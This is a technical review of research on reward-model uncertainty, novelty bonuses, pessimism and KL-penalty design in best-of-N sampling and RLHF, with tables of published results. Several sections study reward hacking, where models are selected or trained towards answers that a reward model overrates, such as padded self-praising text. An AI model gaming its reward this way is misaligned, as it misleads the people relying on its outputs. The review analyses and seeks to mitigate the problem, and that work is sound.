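In *best-of-N* sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. A larger N makes the set more likely to contain an excellent answer, but also more likely to contain one that the reward model badly overrates.

Suppose 100 answers are equally good, 90 of them ordinary and 10 unusual. The reward model's errors average zero for both groups, but their standard deviation is 0.2 for the ordinary answers and 1 for the unusual ones. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the top score among the ordinary answers will be about 0.5 too high on average, and the top score among the unusual ones about 1.5 too high. The highest-scoring answer overall will usually be an unusual one, even though the reward model doesn't overrate unusual answers on average.

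A high score for an unusual answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is good, but it isn't evidence that the answer is bad. Whether to add or subtract points for this uncertainty is a separate choice. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, express both options in one formula, for a reward model that predicts a range of possible rewards instead of a single score:

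$$\tilde r = \pm\,\beta\,\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\pm r/\beta}\right]$$

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty. The plus signs give an optimistic reward and the minus signs a pessimistic one. If the reward model assigns a familiar answer a reward of 1 with probability 1, both versions give 1. If it assigns equal probability to rewards of 0 and 2 for an unusual answer, and β is 0.05, the optimistic reward is 1.97 and the pessimistic one is 0.03. Optimism can help if people will later label the unusual answers and correct the reward model, which doesn't happen in best-of-N sampling with a fixed reward model.

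### How caution scores an answer

Caution adapts random network distillation. It trains the predictor to match a quantity from the reward model instead of a random network, then freezes the predictor before using it.

1. The language model writes answers to a set of training questions. Nobody has to mark them as right or wrong.
2. The frozen reward model processes each answer, and its hidden state at the tenth layer becomes the target, $T(x,y)$.
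3. A smaller network, the predictor $P$, learns to reproduce these hidden states from the question and answer.
4. For each of the N answers to a new question, the predictor's squared error measures how unfamiliar the answer is.
5. Caution subtracts λ times this error from the reward model's score $\hat r$ and chooses the answer with the highest result.

$$\hat r_{\text{caution}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\bigl\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\bigr\|^2$$

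Yu and colleagues standardise scores and errors to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In their published comparisons, λ runs from 0 (the reward model alone) to 1 (the penalty alone), so it must be a mixing weight there, unlike in the formula. If the two weights add up to 1, then at λ = 0.8 an increase of one standard deviation in unfamiliarity cancels out a gain of four standard deviations in reward score.

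The argument for caution concerns answers that are unlike the reward model's training data. The predictor, however, learns from the language model's own answers, which Yu and colleagues use as a convenient substitute for that data. An answer can be unusual for the language model and still resemble many examples in the reward model's training data.

### Results on questions with one right answer

Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and increased N from 1 to 512. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard difficult reasoning tasks from other fields. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

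| How the answer was chosen | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on GSM8K fell almost 8 points from its peak, a clear case of reward hacking without any training. Caution nearly removed the fall and raised the peak. On BigBench-Hard, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 512 was almost always wrong.

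On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the penalty did better without the reward model than with it, so the best policy was to ignore the reward model and pick the most familiar-looking answer. This shows how badly the reward model performed on hard questions, but it is weaker support for combining the two signals, because a user with a new kind of question wouldn't know how much weight to give each.

Prediction error is apparently a much better warning when it is measured on features that the reward model uses. Yu and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with ordinary random network distillation, which uses random features. At λ = 0.8 and N = 512, accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution and 71.2% for the reward model alone. The random features also lowered peak accuracy slightly, from 78.9% to 78.1%.

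Predictors with the reward model's full architecture had about half the error of the simpler ones on familiar answers, but their peak accuracy was lower, at 80.3% to 80.4% compared with 81.5% to 82.7%. Yu and colleagues explain that a very capable predictor also reproduces the features of unusual answers, so its error no longer separates them from typical ones.

### What the theorem assumes

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-N sampling in a simplified setting. Each answer is a vector drawn from a normal distribution, and both the true reward and the reward model's score are linear functions of it. The vector has two parts, one in a small set of "typical" directions and one at right angles to them. The true reward depends only on the typical part, which the reward model scores correctly. All of the reward model's errors come from the other part.

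Under these assumptions, caution's expected advantage over best-of-N sampling grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log N}$. As N increases, the share of the best available reward that caution misses shrinks to zero, while the share that best-of-N sampling misses stays constant. If the errors vary as much as the true reward does, best-of-N sampling misses a share of $1 - 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 29%.

The theorem assumes that anything outside the typical directions adds nothing to the true reward, so a penalty on it removes only error. That assumption rules out answers that are good because they are unusual, so someone who wants original stories would reject it. The theorem also doesn't reproduce the experiments. In the simplified setting, the true quality of the answer chosen by best-of-N sampling keeps rising with N, though more slowly than it could, whereas accuracy on GSM8K fell.

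### Why typical answers tend to be correct

When a question has one right answer, typicality can predict correctness, because a competent model's correct solutions look much alike while its failures can vary widely. Caution measures whether a solution looks like the model's usual solutions, including their layout. It doesn't compare final answers across the N samples, so it can't pick the most common one.

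Formatting probably explains part of the gain. The GSM8K prompt asked for the final number after a special marker. In one published example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong calculation about laundry first among 1,000 answers, even though it lacked the marker, and caution moved it down to 996th. For another question, about a pet shop, caution moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues also say that on easier problems most answers contain the right number but some ignore the format, and that the penalty filters these out. A simple format check or majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, might achieve some of the same improvement, but they don't compare their method with either.

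Other work on selection suggests that a fixed amount of pessimism can be too much. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* introduced a pessimistic method that limits how far the selected answers as a group depart from the model's ordinary output, and proved that its performance doesn't decline as N, the number of candidate answers, grows. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compared this method with ordinary and softened best-of-N sampling. The softened version weights each answer by an exponential function of its score, while the pessimistic method uses a linear one. With a scale parameter of 0.1, the odds of selecting an answer that scores 0.9 over one that scores 0.6 are 20 to 1 under the exponential rule and 1.5 to 1 under the linear rule.

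As N rose to 1,024, the exponential rule led to reward hacking, while the linear one stopped improving early. Hsu and colleagues argue that pessimism works best for prompts where many answers score near the maximum, and optimism where high scores are very rare, because a cautious rule would seldom pick an excellent answer. Their method estimates which case applies to each prompt and adjusts its caution. It did better than either fixed rule on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and AlpacaFarm, a test of general instructions in which a second reward model stood in for human preference.

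### Pessimism during RLHF training

Selection optimises much less strongly against a reward model than training does. Choosing the best of 512 answers can make any one answer at most 512 times more likely, so the KL divergence from the original model can't exceed $\ln 512$, or about 6.2. Training has no such limit, and a language model in training could learn to write answers that the reward model overrates but the predictor scores as familiar. Caution's results therefore don't show that the same penalty would work inside RLHF.

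Some training methods use related penalties. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) is the most direct counterpart. Its reward model estimates its own uncertainty, and during RLHF the method subtracts λ times that uncertainty from the score. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead penalises answers that lie far from the SFT model's answers in the reward model's feature space. The paper relates this to a pessimistic reward. The penalty in that reward has the same form as the elliptical bonus of Tuyls and colleagues, but it measures distance from the average SFT answer and is subtracted from the reward.

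Pessimism doesn't have to penalise everything unfamiliar. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) retrain the reward model to lower its scores for the answers it rates highest among 64 samples, relative to the reference model's answers. The reward model must still predict the recorded human choices, which stops it from marking down good answers without limit. They tested this method, called PET, on TL;DR with 1-billion-parameter Pythia models. The win rates are against human-written summaries, with a larger Qwen model as the judge.

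| Reward model | KL penalty in PPO | Win rate | KL divergence from reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model led to severe reward hacking. Training on the pessimistic one produced summaries about as good as those from standard RLHF, even though the model had moved very far from the reference model. So answers can be unlike the reference model's without being bad, and a penalty on all unfamiliar text would have excluded these summaries. But a large KL divergence doesn't show that a model's answers are varied. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, and Xu and colleagues did not measure how much the summaries differed from one another.

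*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) challenges the premise that familiar answers are safer. The team trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at three values of β, then continued training each version against the average score of three reward models. The version with the highest β, which should stay closest to its reference model, scored 145.8 on their measure of reward hacking, compared with 43.0 and 31.1 for the others. Its answers were also closest to the reward models' training data, yet the reward models disagreed about them most.

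This is weak evidence. Three results fall into a given order by chance one time in six. The measure adds up only the moments when the reward models' score had grown more than true accuracy, which was not the case for most of training. The proposed cause is that a high β makes output less varied before the second round of training, but entropy barely differed between the three versions, at about 0.81 to 0.82. Still, the disagreement among the reward models is a reminder that distance from the training data is only a rough guide to a reward model's errors.

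### What happens to good but unusual answers

Yu and colleagues expect caution to carry over to safety and alignment tasks, but they did not test it on open-ended writing, where the penalty could favour familiar answers over better ones. Suppose an ordinary joke has an average reward score and is half a standard deviation more familiar than average. A better, stranger joke has a reward score two standard deviations above average and is one standard deviation less familiar than average. With 80% of the weight on the penalty, which worked best on GSM8K, the ordinary joke gets 0.4 and the better one gets −0.4, so the better joke is rejected. With 20% on the penalty, they get 0.1 and 1.4, and the better joke is chosen.

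The reward model may also have learned the bias towards typical text that Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated in human raters. Penalising novelty would then lower the scores of unusual answers a second time.

Creative writing needs some protection against reward hacking. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that reward models often favour long texts and texts that end by explaining or praising themselves. In a model trained against an ordinary reward model, these additions averaged 417 in length, about 22% of the average response. In one trained with a reward based on comparing pairs of texts, they made up under 5%. A caution penalty might penalise self-praise if the original model rarely wrote it, but it would also penalise an unfamiliar narrative voice.

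The more often unusual text is bad, the less good writing the penalty would discard. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), annotators judged whether expressions made sense in context. For text by the language model OLMo 2, the odds of a favourable judgement fell by roughly 38% with each standard deviation increase in unpredictability (log perplexity). For the baseline text, apparently written by people, there was no clear relationship. A penalty on unpredictable text may therefore remove a good deal of nonsense from a model's output, but it would be a poor guide to the quality of human prose.

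*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found a similar problem with two methods for making a model's stories less predictable. Both also produced broken stories, often enough to fail a quality standard set in advance. A judge that marks such stories down may be reacting to their incoherence rather than their originality. To find out how caution affects original work, researchers would need unusual stories that readers had independently found to be good.

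Language models cannot yet reliably replace those readers. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), four models judged the creativity of 60 pieces of writing and were right only 52% to 57% of the time, close to guessing. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. For now, a test of caution on fiction would need human judges.

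## Fourth view: build variety into the objective instead of adding a bonus

Novelty bonuses and penalties add a second term to the reward, and the two terms conflict whenever the most novel answer is not the best one. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that variety should follow from the objective itself. They reason that if nobody knows exactly which reward is right, the rational choice is a set of different answers. They call their method Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA). Other researchers keep a single reward and change the KL penalty or the answers the model learns from.

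### When a diversity reward favours wrong answers

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, which earn a reward of 1, and a wrong answer, C, which earns 0. DARLING multiplies an answer's reward by the share of the other sampled answers that differ from it. If the model always gives A, its answers never differ and the average reward is 0. If it gives A and C half the time each, the average is 0.25. A model that has found A but not B can therefore raise its average reward by getting half its answers wrong.

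The best policy for this reward is still half A and half B, which averages 0.5. GX-Chen and colleagues object to how the reward ranks the policies below the best one, since a model may have to pass through them during training. Some methods instead multiply the average reward of a set of answers by the set's diversity. Even the best policy then gives some wrong answers. With sets of four answers, and diversity measured as the share of pairs that differ, that policy gives C about 9% of the time. A reward for entropy has a related fault, because its best policy gives every answer some probability, however bad.

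Adding a bonus causes less trouble in this example. If each answer earns its reward plus α times the share of other answers that differ from it, the best policy gives A half the time and B half the time for any positive α up to 1. When α is 2, the best policy gives C one time in six. GX-Chen and colleagues object that α needs extensive tuning, and this is a real difficulty with reward models because their scores have no natural scale. But CD-RLHF gives its bonus a small weight, so GX-Chen and colleagues' harshest criticisms don't apply to it.

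### Hedging between possible rewards

ROSA replaces the single reward function with several possible ones, each with a probability. The model writes $n$ answers, and each reward function counts only the answer it scores highest:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n\sim\pi}\left[\max_i R(y_i)\right]$$

Here ρ is the probability distribution over reward functions. Suppose half the readers like only joke A, the other half like only joke B, and nobody likes joke C. Then there are two reward functions, one that gives 1 to A and one that gives 1 to B. With two answers per set, the ROSA score is the chance that a random reader likes at least one of them. The table compares this score with a DARLING-style reward, which treats A and B as equally good.

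| Policy | Share of jokes that some readers like | Reward times diversity | ROSA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Half A, half C | 50% | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 30% A, 30% B, 40% C | 60% | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Half A, half B | 100% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

ROSA correctly ranks "always A" above "half A, half C". But it also ranks the third policy slightly above "always A", although 40% of that policy's jokes please nobody. GX-Chen and colleagues' claim that ROSA orders policies correctly by their rewards is therefore too strong. However, replacing C with A or B always raises the ROSA score, whereas it can lower a reward multiplied by diversity.

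During training, ROSA credits each answer with how much the set's best score would fall without it. In the set A, A, B, C, neither copy of A earns credit, because the other would score just as well. B earns credit from the second reward function, so training makes B more likely. As the model improves, more sets contain two good answers and learning slows. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore also test a softer version, which replaces the best score with an average weighted towards high scores.

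The probabilities in ρ control how varied the answers become. If 80% of readers like only A and 20% like only B, the best policy gives A 80% of the time with two answers per set and 61% of the time with four.

This variety makes sense only if the reader sees several answers. In the 80/20 case, a reader who sees two answers from the best policy for $n = 2$ likes at least one of them 84% of the time, compared with 80% if the model always gives A. A reader who sees only one answer from that policy likes it 68% of the time, again compared with 80%. With $n = 1$, the objective is the average reward, and the best policy always gives A. For users who read only one answer, ROSA would therefore reduce the chance of getting an answer they like whenever one taste is more common than another.

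ROSA also needs more information than ordinary RLHF provides. A model can maximize a single reward function by always giving the same answer, so developers have to supply several. They have to define which reward functions are plausible, whereas a bonus requires a definition of what counts as different.

### What the ROSA experiments tested

None of the experiments used human preferences. Only one trained a model with a diversity bonus for comparison, and in it a small transformer wrote lists of integers. One reward function gave 1 if every integer had the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and −1 if none did. The other reversed the signs. The two rewards cancel out for every output, so the model learned nothing from ordinary training. Multiplying the combined reward by diversity didn't help, because the result was still zero. About half of the ROSA model's single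 answers satisfied a given reward function, and the model produced both kinds of list. The task shows what ROSA can do with opposed preferences, but the diversity bonus could not have worked on it.

A larger experiment trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 7,500 mathematics problems with four reward functions. Each gave a reward of 1 to correct answers in a different length range, from under 400 characters to over 4,000. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA's model used all four ranges and solved as many problems. But different lengths do not always mean different content. For one simple calculation with complex numbers, the published answers are 196 and 4,245 characters long, and the longer one repeats the calculation several times and adds general remarks about complex numbers.

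In the last experiment, eight judges scored the answers to each problem, but only six, three or one of them had the correct answer. ROSA performed better than ordinary training and better than two pessimistic methods, which used the lowest of the eight scores or the average minus the standard deviation. It also had higher pass@k on the 2025 AIME. The comparison with the lowest score is weak evidence against pessimism, because if a wrong judge accepts only a wrong answer, there is no answer that all eight judges will accept, and the lowest score is always 0.

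### Why ordinary KL-regularised training settles on few answers

Developers with only one reward function can still change the other half of the objective, the KL penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the usual objective often has no varied solution, so better data, more computing power and perfect optimisation would not help. They start from the closed-form optimum of RLHF, where the relative odds of two answers depend on the gap between their scores, divided by β.

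With β at 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two otherwise equal answers about $10^{43}$ times more likely. Correct answers in mathematics all earn the same reward, so one that starts out 15 times less likely than another stays that way, whatever β is.

If the better answer is also the rarer one, β decides which of them wins. In one example, the common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, while the rare one has 1.0 and −5.95. They become equally likely when β equals

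$$\frac{1.0-0.75}{-4.05+5.95} \approx 0.13$$

When β is 0.15, the common answer is somewhat more likely than the rare one, but at 0.10 the rare answer is more likely. At 0.01, the model would almost never give the common answer. A single β can keep this pair balanced, but another pair would need a different value.

### A larger β, or a different divergence

Kirk and colleagues and Sun and colleagues disagree about whether a larger β increases variety in RLHF. In training with verifiable rewards, the effect of a large β can depend on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with β from 0.001 to 0.3 and compared the results with a method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training. On the PantryPlan task, the highest β gave more diversity than rehearsal (0.93 vs. 0.56) and slightly higher pass@8 (0.83 vs. 0.80). On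 MathIR, it also gave more diversity (0.10 vs. 0.04), but much lower pass@8 (0.21 vs. 0.82).

A large β suited PantryPlan because the model was already varied before training, with a diversity score of 0.91. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) similarly concludes from a theoretical analysis that a KL penalty preserves variety and can help a capable model generalise, but lowers training accuracy and can stop a weak model from learning.

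Another option is to measure the distance from the reference model differently. The standard penalty, called *reverse* KL, penalizes the model for writing text that the reference model rarely writes. *Forward* KL swaps the two models in the formula, so it penalizes the model for giving too little probability to text that the reference model often writes. Researchers have often expected forward KL to preserve variety for that reason.

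The optimum changes accordingly:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where Λ is slightly above the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. In the earlier example of two otherwise equal answers, with β at 0.05 and a gap of 0.5, forward KL makes the better one only 20 times likelier, compared with 22,000 times under reverse KL. With β at 0.001 and a gap of 0.1, forward KL gives odds of 200 to 1 where reverse KL gives $10^{43}$ to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of divergence matters less than β and the scale of the rewards. The formula shows that it can matter a great deal, although odds of 200 to 1 still leave little variety.

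Building variety into the objective clearly reduced alignment in an early test. In *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023, published at ICLR 2024), Wang, Jiang and colleagues extended DPO to other divergences and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. They sampled 25 answers per prompt. Their accuracy figure is apparently how often the trained model favours the same answer as the human labeller, so guessing would give 50%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the trained and reference models with their average, and the α-divergence lies between reverse and forward KL.

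| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | SelfBLEU (lower is more varied) | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Forward KL gave the most varied answers, but its accuracy was close to chance. Jensen–Shannon lowered accuracy by less than half a point but added little variety. One possible reason for forward KL's low accuracy is the reward it implies for an answer in DPO, $-\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. Making a preferred answer likelier can raise its reward by at most β from its starting value, while making a rejected answer less likely can lower its reward by any amount. The training objective therefore gives little incentive to raise good answers far above their starting probability.

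These results come from DPO. When Wang and colleagues added a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty to the reward in PPO, training became unstable because the penalty varied too much for the value function to predict it well. They had to apply the penalty as a separate term in the loss.

Results with verifiable rewards are mixed. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that forward KL produced several styles of solution, while reverse KL produced only one. It also found that pass@k declined with reverse KL or with no KL term. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better in mathematics, probably because forward KL kept more randomness than the task needed.

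A penalty based on forward KL from the reference model also differs from minimising forward KL from the optimal distribution, which would teach the model to cover everything the optimum covers. Doing that exactly would require training on samples from the optimal distribution, which developers do not have. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) approximates this minimisation within each group of sampled answers.

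### Making all good answers equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which works with either kind of KL penalty. MARA sets a threshold for good answers and takes the good answer $z$ that is most probable under the reference model as an anchor. Every good answer $y$ then receives the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

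Answers below the threshold keep their ordinary reward. At the closed-form optimum for reverse KL, the modified reward makes all good answers equally likely, because the extra reward for a rare answer exactly cancels its lower starting probability. With β at 0.05, a good answer that starts out one-tenth as likely as the anchor gets 0.115 more reward.

The extra reward is in effect a gated novelty bonus, similar to the one Maniparambil and colleagues based on a frozen reference model, but the formula fixes its size, so there is no weight to tune. MARA also ignores differences in score above the threshold, so an excellent answer earns no more for its quality than one that only just passes. Because a long text has a lower probability than a short one, the formula also gives longer answers a larger reward. A hundred extra tokens, each with a probability of one half, add about 3.5 to the reward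 when β is 0.05.

In a simple test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model earned a reward for writing either 1 or 2. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, while many runs with MARA gave both numbers about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues then trained a smaller Qwen model on real conversations with a reward model, which is much closer to RLHF. They compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, a similar algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. The last column gives NoveltyBench's count of different answers.

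| Training | Training reward model | Second reward model | EAD | Embedding diversity | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The version with forward KL did best. It led RLOO on the second reward model and in the number of different answers, and each lead was about twice its standard error, so the improvement is probably real. The second reward model wasn't used in training, so reward hacking alone is unlikely to explain the higher score. However, embedding diversity did not increase. The results on drug molecules were similar. In one setting, MARA found 4% more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but they fell into fewer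 structural groups (59 compared with 67, a difference within the margin of error).

### Training on rare, good answers

Preference training offers a way to increase variety without changing either the reward or the KL penalty. In ordinary DPO with a reward model, the model learns to prefer the highest-scoring answer in a pool to the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, choose the pairs differently. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

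1. The model writes a pool of answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers near the top of the range of scores form one group, and answers near the bottom form another. A setting ρ, unrelated to ROSA's, fixes how much of the range each group covers.
3. DivPO takes the most unusual answer from the top group as the preferred one and the most typical answer from the bottom group as the rejected one.
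4. The model trains on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

If the scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, an unusual answer can be the preferred answer only if it scores at least 7. With ρ at 0, the method is ordinary DPO. "Unusual" can mean that the model gives the answer a low probability, that its words are rare in the pool, or that another language model picks it out.

Lanchantin and colleagues first asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to invent people with a first name, a city of birth and a job. It used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. In this task, an automatic check rewarded correctly formatted output. When DPO and DivPO both trained on fresh answers throughout, the average share of unique names, cities and jobs in 10,000 samples was 8.5% after DPO and 54.1% after DivPO. At least 99.8% of outputs were valid with both methods. The 45.6% improvement reported in the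 abstract is the difference in percentage points; the share itself rose more than sixfold.

In the second task, the model listed five keywords for a story, and a reward model scored the list's quality. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more varied than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried different values of β in DPO and different sampling temperatures for the untrained model. At any level of quality, DivPO's keywords were at least as varied as those from either alternative.

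The gains were smaller for whole stories, which the untrained Llama wrote from the keywords.

| Source of the keywords | Different words across 16 stories | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

At 10%, DivPO recovered about half of the variety that DPO had lost, with a small drop in score. At 30%, the stories used a wider variety of words than stories based on the untrained model's keywords but scored slightly lower. Choosing training pairs by novelty therefore still trades quality for variety, even without a bonus in the reward.

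### The reply from supporters of bonuses

Sun and colleagues' comparison at equal β is the best reply to the claim that a bonus must compete with the task reward. CD-RLHF added variety without lowering the reward score, which suggests that a bonus can add variety beyond what β provides. But the comparison covered only one small model and two values of β, too few to show the best result that tuning β alone could achieve.

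DARLING's success with independent judges also weakens the objection that multiplying the reward by diversity misranks policies. Its smaller Llama model already gave varied answers before training, so it didn't start from a single repeated answer, where misranking does the most damage.

Apart from Sun and colleagues' test of β, none of the papers cited here compares a changed objective with a novelty bonus in RLHF on the same model, data and reward model. ROSA's comparison used lists of integers, MARA was compared with GRPO and RLOO, and DivPO was compared with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. On NoveltyBench's measure, MARA gained less over its baselines than DARLING did over its own, but the two used different models, so this doesn't show which method is better.

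## Is the added variety useful, or is it noise?

The four views differ first on what a novelty bonus adds. According to the first, it brings back good answers that RLHF had made rare. Critics suspect that much of the extra variety is rewording or error. CD-RLHF is the best case to examine because Sun and colleagues trained it on human preferences and published both scores and sample outputs.

### How much of the lost variety came back

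On TL;DR, RLHF made summaries more alike than the SFT model's, and the curiosity bonus reversed part of the change. Dividing the gain from the bonus by the loss from RLHF gives the share recovered. Gemma-2B's score for distinct n-grams fell from 0.4041 after SFT to 0.2132 after RLHF, and with CD-RLHF it was 0.2839:

$$\frac{0.2839-0.2132}{0.4041-0.2132}=\frac{0.0707}{0.1909}\approx 37\%$$

The table gives the same calculation for all four models. The first three measures compare wording, and the last compares meaning.

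| Model | Distinct n-grams | EAD | SelfBLEU | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 37% | 41% | 38% | 18% |
| Gemma-7B | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 43% | 38% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51% | 55% | 50% | 11% |

On average, the bonus recovered about a third of the lost variety in distinct n-grams but only 11% of the lost variety in meaning. The two shares are close only for Gemma-7B, where the bonus recovered little of either. The gap suggests the bonus mainly taught the models to reword the same content.

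The choice of lexical measure hardly affects these shares, but it affects how large the gains look. Sun and colleagues describe their distinct n-gram score as an average of five ratios, but the formula in their appendix multiplies them. If each ratio rises by 7%, the product rises by 40%, which is the largest gain they report on TL;DR.

On UltraFeedback, the bonus recovered more of the lost variety in meaning, 17% for the smaller Llama and 40% to 48% for the other models. The task probably matters, because good summaries of one post all have to report what it says and so should be similar in meaning. A general instruction often leaves more room for different answers. Recovering all of the lost variety may not be desirable. The SFT models' summaries had much lower reward scores, so some of their variety probably consisted of mistakes.

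### What the varied summaries contain

Sun and colleagues print ten summaries that Gemma-2B wrote of one Reddit post, five after RLHF training and five after CD-RLHF training. The poster is 23, recently became financially independent, has a linguistics degree and earns $23,000 a year. A master's degree would mean about $40,000 of debt, but a qualification in speech-language pathology could lead to much better pay. The poster asks how common living stipends and tuition waivers are, and whether graduate school is a good idea.

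The second column below lists facts from the post that none of the RLHF summaries mention. The third lists garbled words and claims the post doesn't support.

| Summary | Extra facts from the post | Unsupported or garbled |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF 1 | none | none |
| RLHF 2 | none | housing costs are "prohibitively high" |
| RLHF 3 | none | wants to "build skills" |
| RLHF 4 | none | none |
| RLHF 5 | none | has "no clue" about graduate school (the post says this only of financial aid) |
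| CD-RLHF 1 | none | wants to apply for "next fall" |
| CD-RLHF 2 | none | "23/f", though the post never gives the author's sex; "grearndschools" |
| CD-RLHF 3 | the $40,000; better pay in the new field | calls the whole $40,000 tuition |
| CD-RLHF 4 | the $23,000 salary | "recently learned about graduate school"; "SPEECH/PHARM/PEDIATRIC psychology" |
| CD-RLHF 5 | the linguistics degree | none |

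By the strictest standard, four of the CD-RLHF summaries and three of the RLHF summaries say things that the post does not. The RLHF summaries mostly exaggerate something the post implies. Three of the CD-RLHF summaries contain worse errors, such as an invented date and the wrong field of study. But CD-RLHF also added the cost, the salary and the degree, which would help someone give advice. It added both useful details and noise, in one case in the same summary. Sun and colleagues cite the fourth summary as evidence of greater diversity because it mentions the salary and an interest in a degree, but they do not comment on its errors.

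One post out of 2,000 proves little, and any model can produce an occasional garbled word at a sampling temperature of 1.

Their second published example is more favourable. The prompt supplies a paragraph about carbon dioxide and global warming, and a story in which a steel plant explodes in Tokyo while Osaka plants trees. The model has to write a question that requires both texts to answer. Two of the five RLHF questions ask about demand for steel, which neither text discusses. Only one CD-RLHF question has this flaw, and another asks which city's air quality improved, an idea absent from the RLHF set. However, the explanation accompanying the CD-RLHF question about steel falsely states that the background paragraph links emissions to demand. Sun and colleagues single out the steel question as an example of variety because it uses "decrease" where the others use "increase".

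### What GPT-4o and the annotators could judge

GPT-4o judged which method's answers were more varied. On TL;DR, CD-RLHF's highest win rate was 58%, or 29 wins in 50 comparisons. If there were no ties, chance alone would produce at least 29 wins about one time in six, but if there were many ties, 29 wins would be stronger evidence. On UltraFeedback, CD-RLHF's win rate averaged 62% over four models, or 124 wins in 200 comparisons, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

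GPT-4o was asked to identify both the more diverse set and the set more related to the prompt, but it could choose only one. Its verdicts could therefore reflect relevance as well as variety.

GPT-4o may also be a poor judge when it compares two sets directly. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, asked it to pick the more diverse of two sets of sentences. It chose the second set 87% of the time, even though the order was random. A judge would show this pattern if it ignored the content in 74% of comparisons and picked the second set. With such a judge, a method that should win 70% of comparisons would win only 55%.

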